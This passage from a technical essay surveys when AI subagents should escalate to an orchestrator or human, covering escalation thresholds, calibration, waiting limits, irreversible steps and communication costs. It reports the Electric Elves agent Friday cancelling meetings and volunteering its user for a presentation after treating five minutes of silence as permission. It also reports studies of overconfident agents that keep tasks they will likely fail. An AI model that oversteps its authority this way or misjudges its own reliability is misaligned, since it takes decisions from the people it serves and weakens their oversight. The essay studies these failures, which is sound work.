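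Shaikh proves that the best policy is again a threshold at each step. A higher estimate now makes higher estimates later more likely, so the expected loss from continuing falls as the estimate rises. The loss from escalating stays the same, so the two can cross only once. The proof assumes that the signals are independent given the outcome, which isn't true of real text.

The best threshold for escalating can rise or fall as the work proceeds. Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that it always rises. The junior has reason to escalate early when the remaining steps would use a lot of resources, and reason to wait when it could learn more by continuing. If one more step would use more resources than escalating, the junior should escalate at once, whatever its estimate of the chance of failure. If steps use few resources, it should escalate early only when failure is almost certain.

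### The simulation

Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries, using the costs above and $\kappa = 0.002$ for each of 40 tokens. The junior would answer 60 percent of them correctly. The optimal threshold rose slowly from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumped to 0.75 at the last token, when there was nothing more to learn. With $\kappa$ ten times as large, the threshold stayed near 1 for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 0.20 near token 37 and then rose again.

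The last column below adds the cost of wrong answers to the cost of computing and handing over.

| Policy | Correct answers | Cost of computing and handing over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Senior alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Myopic threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Junior finishes, then may escalate | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
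| Optimal threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The optimal rule escalated 40 percent of queries and the myopic rule 68 percent. The myopic threshold starts at 0.828, above the junior's initial 0.60 chance of success, so the myopic rule sent 62 percent of queries to the senior after a single token, including many the junior would have answered correctly.

A constant threshold did almost as well as the optimal schedule of thresholds, and it is much easier to state in a brief. But Shaikh had to find the constant by trying many values, whereas the optimal schedule followed from the costs and the signal model.

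The pair beat the senior alone only because of how Shaikh set up the simulation. The senior has a 90 percent chance of answering any query correctly, regardless of difficulty. The junior can keep the 60 percent of queries it gets right and pass on the rest, of which the senior still solves 90 percent, so the pair can reach 96 percent accuracy ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.96$). In practice, if one model gets a query wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Shaikh therefore disregards the pair's margin over the senior and compares only the escalation policies.

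The simulated signals were also much more informative than those from real models. A typical signal from a successful run raises the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.86, and one from a failing run lowers it to about 0.27.

### A small test on real models

Shaikh published three predictions before testing them on real models. At equal cost, escalating partway through should give better results than either choosing a model at the start or checking the junior's confidence after it has finished. The running estimate should distinguish successes from failures more accurately as the work proceeds. The advantage of escalating partway should shrink as the estimate becomes less well calibrated.

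The test used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder model on 257 short programming tasks, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the junior and the 7-billion-parameter version as the senior. The junior solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the senior 80.9 percent. The senior solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, so no escalation policy could have raised the share solved above 83.3 percent.

The first prediction held against the only alternative Shaikh tested. To reach about 75 percent accuracy, the pair used 30 percent fewer tokens when the junior could escalate partway through a task than when it always finished its attempt first. With a threshold of 0.5, the junior escalated 37 percent of tasks, on average 29 percent of the way through, and the pair used slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone. These figures count tokens from the larger and smaller models equally, so the saving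 in money is probably smaller. Shaikh didn't test a system that chooses the model at the start.

The second prediction held too. The chance that the estimate ranked a successful run above a failing one rose from 0.51, about the same as a coin toss, to 0.76. Shaikh did not test the third prediction. The test also used a constant threshold, so it supports the running estimate and early handover but does not provide evidence about the optimal schedule.

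A handover can be temporary. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) describes a small model that proposes one action at a time and calls a larger cloud model for that action if its confidence falls below a set threshold. This is closer to a subagent that asks its orchestrator one question and then continues.

### Calibration limits any threshold

A threshold is only as good as the probability that the agent compares with it. Shaikh proves that at the myopic threshold, the extra cost from using an estimate $\hat{B}_t$ in place of the correct $B_t$ is at most

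$$L\,\mathbb{E}\,|B_t-\hat{B}_t|,$$

the cost of a mistake times the average error in the estimate. To see the effect, Shaikh added "confidently wrong" cases to the simulation, in which a failing run gives off the signals of a successful one. When these made up 30 percent of the failing cases, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent. The junior also escalated less, 37 percent of the time instead of 47, although it needed more help. No threshold on that signal could have recovered these cases, because they looked the same as successes.

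The dinar problem could easily be of this kind. Truncating 4.125 to 412 hundredths is simple, so a subagent that obeys its brief may show no hesitation. Signals of difficulty could therefore miss a brief that is wrong but easy to carry out.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a single decision with a human who is always right. If $c_\ell$ is the loss from escalating and $c_w$ is the loss from an error, a well-calibrated agent should escalate when its chance of being correct is below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. This is Shaikh's final threshold with $q=1$. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from escalating, the threshold is 75 percent. An agent that overestimates its chance of being correct by ten percentage points will in effect use a threshold of 65 percent, and the expected loss grows with the size of the bias. In the paper's tests of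 eight language models, the models were overconfident in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition.

The gap can be much larger than ten points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted 77 percent success but succeeded 22 percent of the time. With Shaikh's costs and a final threshold of 0.75, such an agent would keep its task at an expected cost of 0.78, although escalating would cost 0.25. Estimates made before the work also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. This seems to conflict with Shaikh's second prediction, but Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for their estimates, while Shaikh fitted a separate predictor to the probabilities of the junior's tokens.

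Good calibration is not enough to decide which tasks to escalate, either. A model that succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always gives its chance as 60 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for this decision because they are the same for every task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that calibration at each step provides limited information about whether the whole run will succeed, because errors in a long task depend on one another. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence at every step on the eventual outcome. This needs no extra labels, because reinforcement learning already runs each task several times and records which runs succeed.

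### What went wrong in the Electric Elves

Shaikh's senior model always replies, but an orchestrator may be busy and a human may be away. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) studied this problem in the Electric Elves, an office assistant used by a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had a software agent named Friday. Its jobs included deciding whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting.

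Friday first learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own judgement. This worked better, but Friday still made some serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalizing too far from its examples, and on a different occasion volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. One Friday also delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

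Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, $H(5)A$ means the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent decides. A third kind of step, $\mathcal{D}$, changes the team's schedule to buy time, for example by postponing the meeting. Under the strategy $H\mathcal{D}HA$, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, keeps waiting for the human, and only then decides itself.

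The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon a reply is likely, and how much the delay costs everyone else. Suppose the human's decision is worth $Q_H$ and the agent's $Q_A$. Let $W(t)$ be the total cost of waiting until time $t$, and $P(t)$ the probability density of a reply at that moment. Asking and then acting alone at time $s$ is worth

$$\int_0^s P(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \Pr(\text{no reply by } s)\,[Q_A - W(s)].$$

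In their model, no single strategy was best in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting alone was worth 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely was worth $-277$, and asking with a time limit was worth 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting alone, and adding a postponement reduced the value from 14.6 to 7.7.

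The new version planned its steps in advance and heavily penalized wrong cancellations. It also could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Scerri and colleagues report that the system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and the earlier disasters never recurred. They had no control group, and the users were members of their own research group, so this is stronger evidence that planning fixed those faults than that it found the best strategy.

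When the researchers varied the penalty for changing the schedule, Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. If it was small, Friday's own mistakes did little harm. If it was very large, Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting alone. As colleagues' waiting time became more valuable, Friday also asked more often at first, then less often because it couldn't risk a slow reply.

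### How long to wait

Suppose a reply from the orchestrator would prevent 40 units of loss, and the chance that it arrives in any given minute is 0.2. The expected benefit of waiting another minute is then $0.2 \times 40 = 8$ units. If the first minute of delay causes 1 unit of loss, the second 2 and so on, the loss equals the benefit in the eighth minute, so the subagent should stop waiting after 8 minutes. There is an 83 percent chance that the reply arrives by then.

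This plan is worth about 19.2 on average. Waiting indefinitely for a reply is worth only 15, because a few very long waits greatly reduce the average. A limit of five minutes is worth 18.3, nearly as much as the best limit, so in this example having a limit matters more than its exact length.

If delay does a steady 5 units of harm a minute, the subagent should keep waiting indefinitely, since each minute of waiting is still worth 8, but if the harm is a steady 10, it shouldn't wait at all. Scerri and colleagues prove this more generally. If the chance of a reply is constant and the harm from delay doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back.

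A constant chance of a reply is often unrealistic, because silence is evidence that the message didn't arrive or that the orchestrator is stuck. Suppose there is an even chance that the orchestrator is available. If it is, it replies with probability 0.4 each minute, and otherwise it never replies. The chance of a reply in the first minute is still 0.2. But after three silent minutes, the chance that the orchestrator is available has fallen to about 18 percent, and the expected gain from waiting a fourth minute is only 2.8, less than the loss of 4 from the delay. The subagent should stop waiting after 3 minutes instead of 8.

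The value of buying time depends on the same probabilities. If the subagent could reset the penalty for delay to its starting level after those 8 minutes, and the chance of a reply were still 0.2, the reset would be worth up to 19.2. After the three minutes without a reply in the second case, it would be worth only 1.8. In the billing job, the price-list copy might buy time by asking for the invoice tests to run before the step that needs the new prices.

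An agent also loses less time by waiting if it has work that doesn't depend on the answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent with a question pending can do such work or search for the answer itself, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds. It can do only one of these in each period, so searching still uses up working time. If the price-list copy has six minutes of independent work, it starts losing time only when that work runs out. If it continues with dependent work instead, the answer may lose value. Gulati and colleagues measured this decline for different kinds of information.

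Many deployed systems can tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 66 percent of production agents had response-time limits of minutes or longer, and another 17 percent had no explicit limit. These figures describe how long users will wait for a result and do not directly measure the effect of one agent waiting for another, but they suggest that waiting a few seconds for an orchestrator's reply would rarely break a deadline.

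An orchestrator and a subagent can wait on each other forever if the orchestrator does nothing until the subagent returns its report and the subagent does nothing until the orchestrator answers. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that checks for this before a required wait begins, by making sure the recipient can answer without first needing the asking agent's finished work. When a wait times out, the system keeps the question on record as unresolved and can refer it to the agent's superior, who can seek clarification, assign a replacement task or remove an outdated dependency. The system never counts a missing answer as approval. A rule like that would have stopped Friday from treating five minutes of silence as permission to cancel a meeting.

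### When a mistake cannot be undone

Deleting the only exact copy of the prices is much worse than delaying a meeting. If a reply would save 4,000 instead of 40, the same calculation gives a wait of 800 minutes, which in practice means not taking the step without an answer. But a subagent can do this only if it recognizes which steps are dangerous.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often an agent must ask for help when it doesn't know in advance which actions are safe. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these chances. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor. The goal is for the agent to end up almost as safe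 as the mentor while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $K$,

$$|\mu(x,m(x)) - \mu(x,m(x'))| \le K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Using the mentor's advice from a nearby situation $x'$ is therefore nearly as safe as using the right advice for $x$.

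Even with this assumption, there is no general guarantee of safety if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero. In the worst case, catastrophe then becomes almost certain as the run gets longer, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows every situation in advance.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section is no help in the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and $K=1$, the agent never asks about at least nine tenths of the sections and can only guess in them. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of getting through the run is roughly $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

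The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn. The agent must know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's. Either this set has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in any small region, or it has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension limits how many situations the policies can label in every possible way. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter limit that allows an adversary to pick each situation. Under either condition, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks can both go to zero.

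The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, which it corrects by occasionally asking the mentor for advice at random. It also asks whenever the mentor's advice in a similar enough situation doesn't support its planned action. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The guarantee can require many questions. With two possible actions and situations described by $n$ numbers, the upper bound on questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from factors that depend on the problem. Over a million steps, that expression is 100,000 for $n=1$ and about 720,000 for $n=10$. A practical system might need far fewer questions, but the theorem alone doesn't show that asking will soon become rare.

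A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the positive result to agents that must also do useful work. Without help, an agent facing two untried actions can't tell which leads to lasting success and which to lasting ruin. With a mentor and the same kind of assumptions, the agent's average reward shortfall relative to the mentor goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

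For subagents, the most useful part is the rule of asking when a situation is unfamiliar. It could catch some cases where the agent is confident but wrong, because the first price with three decimal places is unusual even if converting it seems easy. But the agent has to judge similarity well. If it treats 4.125 dinars as just another price close to 4.12, it won't ask. The guarantees also apply to an agent that remembers the mentor's answers over a long run, whereas a subagent usually starts with a fresh context. Unless the orchestrator includes earlier answers in new briefs, the next copy will have to ask about the dinar again.

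## Theory: the cost of communication in a team

Besides answering subagents' questions, the orchestrator belongs to a team in which each member sees part of the situation and can send a message or stay silent. Every message takes up somebody's attention, so whether a subagent should report something depends partly on what the others already expect and on whether one of them would raise it anyway.

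### A shared payoff and a price on messages

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) models such teams as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process with direct communication (Dec-POMDP-Com).

In the two-agent version, the world is in one of the states in $S$. Each agent $i$ picks an action from $A_i$, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. Each agent then receives its own observation from $\Omega_i$, with probabilities given by $O$. It can send a message from the set $\Sigma$ at a cost $C_\Sigma$, or stay silent at no cost. The process ends after $T$ steps. The whole team shares the reward $R$, so no agent gains by misleading another. Each agent needs one rule for acting and another for sending messages, and both can depend on all the observations and messages it has received.

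Finding the best pair of rules is hard. With two possible observations and two actions, a ten-step plan has to cover 1,023 histories, so each agent has $2^{1023}$ possible plans for its actions alone. The value of each plan also depends on the other agent's plan. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and researchers believe that solving such problems exactly takes doubly exponential time.

Free communication would change this if the agents' messages together revealed the full state. The agents would then share everything at every step and act as a single decision-maker, and the time needed to find the best plan would grow only polynomially with the number of states. Adding a communication cost brings back the original worst case, because the cost might be so high that the agents should never send a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) also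 analyzes the difficulty by how much the agents can observe and what messages cost. Marcotte, Wang and colleagues note that most methods that directly calculate a message's effect on the team's reward can handle only a few agents, states and actions.

Messages between language-model agents always have some cost, because the orchestrator has to read them even if tokens cost nothing. This cost also affects what a message should contain. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if every message costs the same and the agents' observations together determine the state, an agent can do no better than send its latest observation. If longer messages cost more, sending only part of that observation may be better. Longer messages do cost more for subagents, so they have to choose what to include as well as when to write.

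### The meeting problem

Goldman and Zilberstein's *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) works through an example in which two agents try to meet as soon as possible on a 10-by-10 grid. Neither can see the other, and any attempted move may fail, leaving the agent where it is. They start by agreeing to meet halfway along a shortest path between them. Later they can tell each other their positions, at a cost, and choose a new halfway point.

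Suppose two agents start 12 squares apart and plan to meet halfway, and each move succeeds 40 percent of the time. After several steps, one agent has advanced five squares and the other only one. If they keep the old meeting place, they need about 12.5 more steps on average, because the first agent will probably arrive early and wait. If they tell each other their positions and agree to meet at the new halfway point, each has three squares left to walk and the average falls to about 9.3 steps. If both had advanced three squares, the halfway point would be unchanged and sharing their positions would have saved no steps.

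An agent doesn't know which of these has happened until it communicates. An agent following the "myopic-greedy" rule plans as if it could communicate only once. For each possible time, it calculates the expected total cost of walking until then, communicating, and continuing in silence to the new meeting place, and it picks the time with the lowest total. After the exchange it repeats the calculation from the new distance, so in practice the agents can communicate several times.

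The table shows how many steps the agents should wait before telling each other their positions, when moves succeed 40 percent of the time and each step carries a penalty of 1.

| Price of an exchange | 5 squares apart | 12 squares apart | 18 squares apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 22 |

Agents wait longer before communicating when the cost of communication is higher, because good and bad luck need time to add up to something worth correcting. When the cost is high, the wait also grows with distance. At a cost of 0.1, distance hardly affects the wait.

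For agents that started in opposite corners, Goldman and Zilberstein report an average joint cost of 51.5 without communication and 37.3 with free communication at every step. When communicating had a price of 1, the myopic-greedy agents had a joint cost of 37.8 and shared their positions 3.9 times. These costs seem to exclude the price of communicating, since otherwise the myopic-greedy agents would have moved more efficiently than agents that communicated freely at every step. Adding that price brings the total to about 41.7 for the myopic-greedy agents and 56.0 for agents that communicate at every step. At this price, communicating at every step is therefore worse than not communicating at all, although it lets the agents meet soonest.

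### Selective, constant and no communication

*Optimal communication and control strategies in a multi-agent MDP problem* (Sudhakara, Kartik and colleagues, 2021) compares these three approaches. Two agents each defend a system. In each step, a safe system comes under attack with probability 0.3, and defending an attacked system makes it safe with probability 0.6. The team loses 20 in every step in which at least one system is under attack. If both agents defend at once, it loses another 150. Each agent sees only its own system, so an agent whose system is under attack would benefit from knowing whether the other is about to defend too.

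The agents can reveal both systems' states to each other at a cost. The table gives the expected total cost with a discount factor of 0.95, which makes later losses count for less.

| Price of communicating | Best selective rule | Never communicate | Always communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.86 | 120.42 | 105.86 |
| 1 | 108.45 | 120.42 | 116.12 |
| 2 | 111.05 | 120.42 | 126.37 |
| 4 | 116.24 | 120.42 | 146.89 |
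| 8 | 120.42 | 120.42 | 187.96 |

At a communication cost of 2, communicating selectively is better than never communicating, which is better than always communicating. When the cost rises to 8, the best selective rule is never to communicate.

In the table, each extra unit of price adds about 10.26 to the cost of constant communication, but only about 2.6 to the cost of the selective rule between prices of 0 and 4. Agents using the selective rule therefore defend their systems as well as agents that communicate constantly, with about a quarter of the messages, after discounting.

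This is a strong argument against telling subagents to report everything. Here communication can save at most 14.56, the gap between silence and unpenalized constant contact. Constant communication becomes worse than silence once the penalty for each communication passes about 1.4, while some selective communication is still worthwhile at 4. In a second example, where one system is attacked far more often than the other, constant communication is worse than silence at a penalty of 2, but the best selective rule still has a tiny advantage over silence at 16. An orchestrator swamped by reports might reasonably want fewer, but telling its subagents to stop reporting altogether could be a serious mistake.

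To find the best rules, Sudhakara and colleagues imagine a coordinator who knows only what both agents know. It gives each agent an instruction such as "communicate if your system is under attack", and the agent applies the instruction to what it sees. An orchestrator that writes an escalation rule into a brief does much the same thing. The method also allows for a cap on the total number of messages, or a minimum or maximum gap between them. But the number of possible instructions doubles with every additional situation an agent might be in, so exact solutions quickly become impractical.

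### Why short-sighted rules misjudge messages

A simpler approach is to calculate the value of information for a message now and send it if that exceeds the price. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, write agent $i$'s value of communication as

$$\text{VoC} = \sum_{s_j} P(s_j)\,[V^*(s_i,s_j) - C - V(s_i,s_j)].$$

Here $s_i$ is what agent $i$ knows about its own part of the job, and $P(s_j)$ is its belief about the other agent's part. $V$ is the value of continuing the current plan, $V^*$ is the value of the best new plan once both agents know everything, and $C$ is the cost of communication. The formula assumes that neither agent will communicate later and that the other agent will never start the conversation.

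Alice has gone to buy ingredients while Bob starts cooking. The shop may be out of stock or Alice's car may break down, so by this formula Bob should keep phoning her. In real life he doesn't need to, because he knows she would call if something went wrong.

Becker and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. One agent makes a discovery that has an even chance of requiring the other to change its plan. The team earns 12 if the plan fits the discovery and 2 if it doesn't. When a change is needed, the first agent gains $10 - C$ by reporting the discovery. The other agent doesn't know what the first has discovered, so it expects to gain $5 - C$ by asking.

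If a message costs 4, communicating is worthwhile by both calculations. The second agent always asks, and the team earns $12 - 4 = 8$. If it had waited, the first agent would have written only when necessary, and the team would have earned $12 - 0.5 \times 4 = 10$. If a message costs 5, the second agent stops asking and the team earns 9.5. So under the short-sighted rule, the team does better when a message costs 5 than when it costs 4.

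An orchestrator that keeps asking its subagents whether everything is fine makes Bob's mistake if they can be relied on to report problems. The opposite mistake is for the orchestrator to wait for reports while each subagent waits to be asked, so that problems go unreported. The brief should therefore specify who should start the conversation, especially since identical copies may have no other way to settle it.

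Like Shaikh's myopic threshold, the formula ignores the option of waiting a step before deciding. In another example from Becker and colleagues, two agents make discoveries one after the other. On average, reporting each important discovery immediately takes one message, while waiting for the second discovery takes half a message and earns the same reward. In the billing job, a copy that has just seen its first odd price might do better to scan the remaining currencies and send one complete report, as long as it doesn't convert anything in the meantime.

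Becker and colleagues correct both errors by having the agents choose their communication rules jointly and look a few steps ahead. They tested the method on simulated Mars rovers and on satellites that had to scan the same place at the same time. The satellites sent too many messages under the short-sighted rule, and the corrected rule did better except when messages were free or never useful. Carlin and Zilberstein (2009) identify the same errors in agents that see even their own situation imperfectly.

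These results apply to agents that calculate the value of a message in a particular way. A language model may not consider a message's value at all, so the results don't mean that language-model agents will over-communicate.

### Sending a message only when the receiver is far off

Work on remote estimation gives a simpler rule. A sensor watches a changing quantity that a distant receiver has to estimate. In Lipsa and Martins's *Remote State Estimation With Communication Costs for First-Order LTI Systems* (2011), the sensor transmits either a number or a free symbol that stands for no message, and the aim is to minimize the squared error plus the communication cost. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *On the optimal thresholds in remote state estimation with communication costs*, credit that paper and a 2013 paper by Nayyar and colleagues with the central result that the sensor should transmit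 when the receiver's error would otherwise pass a threshold.

Chakravorty and Mahajan's *Fundamental limits of remote estimation of autoregressive Markov processes under communication constraints* (2015) extends this to processes that run indefinitely. The quantity follows

$$X_{t+1} = aX_t + W_t,$$

where $W_t$ is random noise, equally likely to push the value up or down and more likely to be small than large. After a message, the receiver knows the current value. After silence, it multiplies its last estimate $\hat X_{t-1}$ by $a$. The sender can do the same calculation, so it knows what the receiver expects. It should transmit when

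$$|X_t - a\hat X_{t-1}| \ge k.$$

The threshold $k$ stays the same over time and is higher when messages cost more.

Suppose a number goes up or down by one at each step, each with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays the same. The team loses one unit per step for each unit of error in the receiver's estimate, and each message subtracts a further fixed amount. If that amount is 1, the paper's formulas give a threshold of 1, so the sender should report every change. If it is 20, the threshold is 4, the sender transmits about once every 27 steps, and the average error is 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold for the same amount rises to 5, since the loss from a message is immediate and the benefit comes later.

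The timing of messages matters even when their number stays the same. With a threshold of 3, this sender transmits once every 15 steps on average, and the average squared error is 1.33. The error rises to 4.2 if it transmits every fifteenth step, and to 8.4 if it transmits at random at the same rate. A subagent that reports when something departs from the plan should therefore be more useful than one that sends the same number of updates on a schedule. The comparison is only suggestive, because real jobs rarely drift the way a random number does.

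For a subagent, the relevant distance is between what it has found and what the orchestrator would assume if it heard nothing. Finding 900 prices in dollars instead of the expected 1,000 may change nothing, while a single price in dinars might show that the whole format is wrong. So the distance should reflect how much harm the orchestrator's mistaken belief could do, which may not match how strange the discovery looks.

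### What silence conveys

Under a threshold rule, the receiver can infer from silence that the error is still below the threshold. Chakravorty and Mahajan use the term "silent set" for the range of errors in which the sender doesn't transmit. In the example with a threshold of 3, a receiver that hears nothing knows its estimate is off by at most 2.

Silence can even be more informative than a message. *Optimal Estimation with Limited Measurements and Noisy Communication* (2015) considers a sender whose messages arrive with noise. The sender should sometimes stay silent even if it has enough transmissions left to send one at every remaining step, because silence implies that the value lies within a fixed interval, and the receiver can learn more from that than from a noisy version of the value.

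How much an orchestrator can learn from a subagent's silence depends on whether the orchestrator knows the reporting rule and the subagent follows it. Suppose one brief in ten is wrong. If subagents always notice and report a wrong brief, silence means that the brief is right. If they report only half of the wrong ones, a silent subagent's brief is still wrong with probability $0.05/0.95$, or about 5 percent. If they report one in five, the figure is about 8 percent, only slightly below the original 10 percent. An orchestrator that treats silence as confirmation therefore assumes that its subagents rarely miss or withhold problems.

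Silence may also mean that a message got lost or the subagent has crashed. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) studies a receiver that can tell a failed transmission from no transmission. The best rule still uses thresholds, but the sender may tolerate a larger error in one direction than in the other, so a failed transmission hints at which side the value lies on. An orchestrator could similarly learn something from a record that a subagent tried to ask a question, even if the question never arrived. A maximum gap between messages, like the one Sudhakara and colleagues allow for, would help the orchestrator distinguish a subagent with nothing to report from one that has stopped working.

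### Where the models fit language-model agents badly

In most of these models, an agent can send a message at any time if it accepts the penalty for doing so. A subagent may be unable to send one until it returns its final report, and its own actions can affect when it can next communicate. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) allows for this with a model called the SDec-POMDP, in which each agent $i$ has a random time $\tau_i$ until it can next share information. That time can depend on the state of the world and the agents' actions. Agents with $\tau_i = 0$ pool their observations on a "blackboard" and act on a joint plan, while the rest act on their own memories.

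This model provably includes permanent silence, constant sharing, delayed messages and the Dec-POMDP-Com as special cases. It also includes a reason to escalate early that the simpler models leave out. If a subagent is about to start a long migration during which it can't send messages, it should ask about the dinar first, even if it would otherwise have waited to learn more.

In the SDec-POMDP, messages still arrive instantly and without noise. Goldman and Zilberstein also assume a shared language and leave how agents come to understand each other to separate work. Language-model agents write in ordinary prose, which the reader can misunderstand. If the price-list copy reports that "dinar prices need three decimals", the orchestrator may think that only the display has to change. The stored prices then stay wrong despite the message, and both sides may believe they have settled the matter.

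A more basic difficulty is that these planning methods require a list of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. Becker and colleagues compute every agent's rule in advance from a complete model of the problem. Nobody had put the dinar on such a list, and if the orchestrator had thought of the dinar, it would probably have written a different brief. A subagent also has to guess from the brief what its orchestrator expects, whereas a remote sensor can calculate exactly what its receiver expects.

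The brief can make that guess easier by stating the assumptions behind each instruction. Given the instruction "store prices as whole cents, because every currency we use has two decimal places", the subagent can compare the assumption with what it finds, even if nobody listed the currencies that might break it. The subagent's silence then means only that it noticed no conflict with the assumptions in its brief. Assumptions that the orchestrator didn't write down may still be wrong.

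## Theory: one escalation rule shared by many copies

Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so a copy that decides whether to report a surprise is in effect deciding for every copy with the same brief and evidence. A reporting threshold that looks right for one subagent when the others' behaviour is held fixed can therefore be wrong when the whole team uses it.

### Planning ahead and deciding on the spot

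Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied a decision maker who can't tell which of several occasions it faces. Their example is a driver who must take the second exit off a highway to get home. Home is worth 4, the first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look alike, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

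If he must do the same thing at every exit, his best plan is to keep driving and stay at the motel. Suppose he has chosen that plan and now reaches an exit. There is an even chance that it is the second, so turning off seems to be worth 2 on average, twice as much as the motel. He has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit, yet he wants to change his plan. If he always reasoned like this, he would turn off at the first exit and get 0.

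Tossing a coin helps. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest, at 1.33, when $p = 2/3$. The conflict remains, though. At an exit, he would now like to turn off more often than he planned. The only random plan that he wouldn't want to revise on the road is to turn off with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19. A driver who lets his judgement on the road override the plan ends up worse off on average.

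Piccione and Rubinstein also describe an older interpretation of such problems, from a 1957 paper by Isbell. In it, the decision maker is an organization whose agents share the same interests, act on different occasions and follow instructions. The organization "forgets" because the instructions have to be simple or because the agents communicate poorly. This describes an orchestrator and its subagents quite well. For example, a copy that finds a dinar price can't tell whether it is the first to find one or the fifth.

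The driver can remove the conflict by treating his behaviour at the other exit as fixed by the plan. With $p = 2/3$, he then estimates at an exit that turning off and continuing are each worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that, under this assumption, the best advance plan never gives him a reason to deviate, although they are unsure whether the assumption is the right way to reason. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and at the exit do differ, but without any paradox. The dispute matters little for an orchestrator writing a brief, because even Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

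Their model rules out any external memory aid, and escalation is one. If the driver could phone someone who had counted the exits, he would get home and receive 4, three times his best result without help. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as this kind of ratio and separates the benefit of remembering from that of learning something new. In one of its examples, a forgetful player can get at most 2/3, a player with perfect memory gets 3/2, and a player who also learns the outcome of a chance event gets 2.

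A reply from the orchestrator can provide both benefits by telling a copy that a sibling has already reported the dinar and passing on what the user said about Kuwait. Either fact may remove the conflict between the plan and the copy's own judgement, because the copy no longer has to guess which situation it is in. But choosing which facts to share is hard in general. Berker and colleagues prove that finding the best use for a limited amount of extra memory is NP-hard, even with a single player and a tool that supplies the best strategy for any given memory.

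### When no copy can improve the result alone

Team theory, which Marschak and Radner set out in a 1972 book, studies agents that share a goal but observe different things. In the summary by Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, agent $i$ observes $\eta_i(s)$ when the world is in state $s$, and its rule $\delta_i$ turns that observation into a decision. The team wants the rules that maximize

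$$\sum_s p(s)\,u\big(s,\,\delta_1(\eta_1(s)),\dots,\delta_N(\eta_N(s))\big).$$

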